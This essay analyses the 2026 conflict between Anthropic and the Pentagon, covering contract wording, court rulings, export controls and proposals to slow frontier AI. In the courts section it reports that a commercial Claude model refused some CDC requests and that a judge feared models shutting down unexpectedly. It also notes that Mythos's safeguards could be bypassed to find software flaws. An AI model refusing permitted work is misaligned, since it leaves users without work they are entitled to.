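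OpenAI relied on technical control to reconcile the two. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on a drone or other device in the field. The company would run and update its own safety filters, and its cleared engineers would work alongside military users. Anthropic had prohibitions in writing but no way to enforce them, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept more control over the system. OpenAI can fairly say that its arrangement is easier to check.

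The wording gives OpenAI less protection. The clause on weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The Decoder thought "all lawful purposes" left plenty of room for interpretation. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand now, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but elsewhere refers only to "applicable" law, so outsiders cannot confirm that the whole contract refers to current law and policy.

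OpenAI obtained stronger wording within days. Wording added on 2 March prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Public pressure probably helped, since angry users had pushed Claude above ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI also said it would join a planned Pentagon working group of AI company leaders, asked the government to offer every company the same terms, and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

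This is some evidence that a cooperative company can obtain limits. How much OpenAI changed is less clear, because the company says the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, which disagreed.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
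|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Decision | Struck down one designation | Upheld the other by 2 to 1 |
| Did the government retaliate for criticism? | Yes | No |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because nothing suggested it would sabotage its model | Yes, because its limits could make Claude unreliable in operations |

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the Washington majority, on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Lin had found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. But a model can also refuse requests because of its training, and in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Katsas's concern therefore had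 some basis, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and could have looked for such refusals.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk that Congress had in mind, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical systems creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good argument for choosing another supplier, but it does not explain why contractors should have to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin blocked that order along with Trump's ban.

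Lin's ruling was still in force in late September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing. Retired officers, 149 former judges, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google had filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's place at the Pentagon, because Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

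### Export controls and access before release

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The department acted because the safeguards could be bypassed to find software flaws, a weakness that Anthropic said competitors' models shared. Anthropic had itself warned officials about what Mythos could do in cyberattacks, and this warning may have drawn attention to its own products.

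The order is ambiguous evidence about influence. Anthropic's supporters could see it as a second punishment in four months. But people who worry about AI have long wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous release, and here a government did so. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests officials were not acting only against Anthropic.

An executive order that same month set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the government has a licensing system in practice. The framework is still evidence that Washington doesn't listen only to people who want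 faster development, since it lets officials look for dangers before release. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

### State laws and the calls for a slower pace

States have gone further than the federal government. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois will require independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anthropic endorsed the California bill in September 2025, but state legislators had already written it, so the endorsement does not show that building frontier models gave the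 company decisive influence over the bill.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. The administration had not requested a slowdown, so the executives' call for one weakens the idea that company leaders tell the government only what it wants to hear.

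Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out legislation that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The charge has some merit. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. A revenue threshold like New York's removes much of this problem by exempting smaller companies, and the waiting period would burden the leading companies most.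 But safety advocates were also suspicious of Anthropic. In October they had criticised a confidential bill it was circulating in Congress as weaker than the main bill already there, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite wording that would have overridden some state laws.

In early December Amodei's plan was still a proposal, and a prominent adviser to the president opposed it. The company heads had gotten their views onto the front pages and drawn answers from officials, but they had not yet changed federal law.

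### When contrary advice might survive

An AI company has several protections that a scientist on the government's payroll lacked. Oppenheimer could not take his security clearance to another employer, but Anthropic owns its models, sells them to other customers, and could publish its objections and sue. It also has more to lose. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and Hegseth's order to contractors showed that the government can reach a company's private customers. A company also loses its standing as a frontier developer if it stops building, whereas Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe would have kept their reputations if they had never worked on another weapon. The company's advice on slowing down therefore always competes with its own need to keep up.

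Rabi gained influence with Eisenhower by presenting restraint as a national advantage, but Eisenhower already wanted to halt nuclear tests. Amodei argued similarly that selling the most advanced chips to China would give away an American lead. In December 2025 Trump still allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also appealed to national advantage, arguing that the world should depend on American technology. When both sides can make the same appeal, the president's own preferences probably matter more than the framing.

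A company can keep its access to government by finding a second sponsor there, much as Teller found other sponsors when the AEC turned him down in 1952. In April 2026, less than two months after Trump's ban, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and Lin cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. But both agencies answer to the president, as does the Commerce Department, which stopped Mythos two months later. Courts and state legislatures are more dependable allies for a company the president opposes because they do not answer to him.

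A company that supplies something the government needs has power only while the government would struggle to replace it. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because other suppliers were available. If four companies each decided independently, with an even chance of refusing his clause, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines, so the companies might have obtained firmer limits by jointly insisting on the same wording. They would also have risked being forced to comply, since Hegseth had already raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act against a supplier whose product he wanted.
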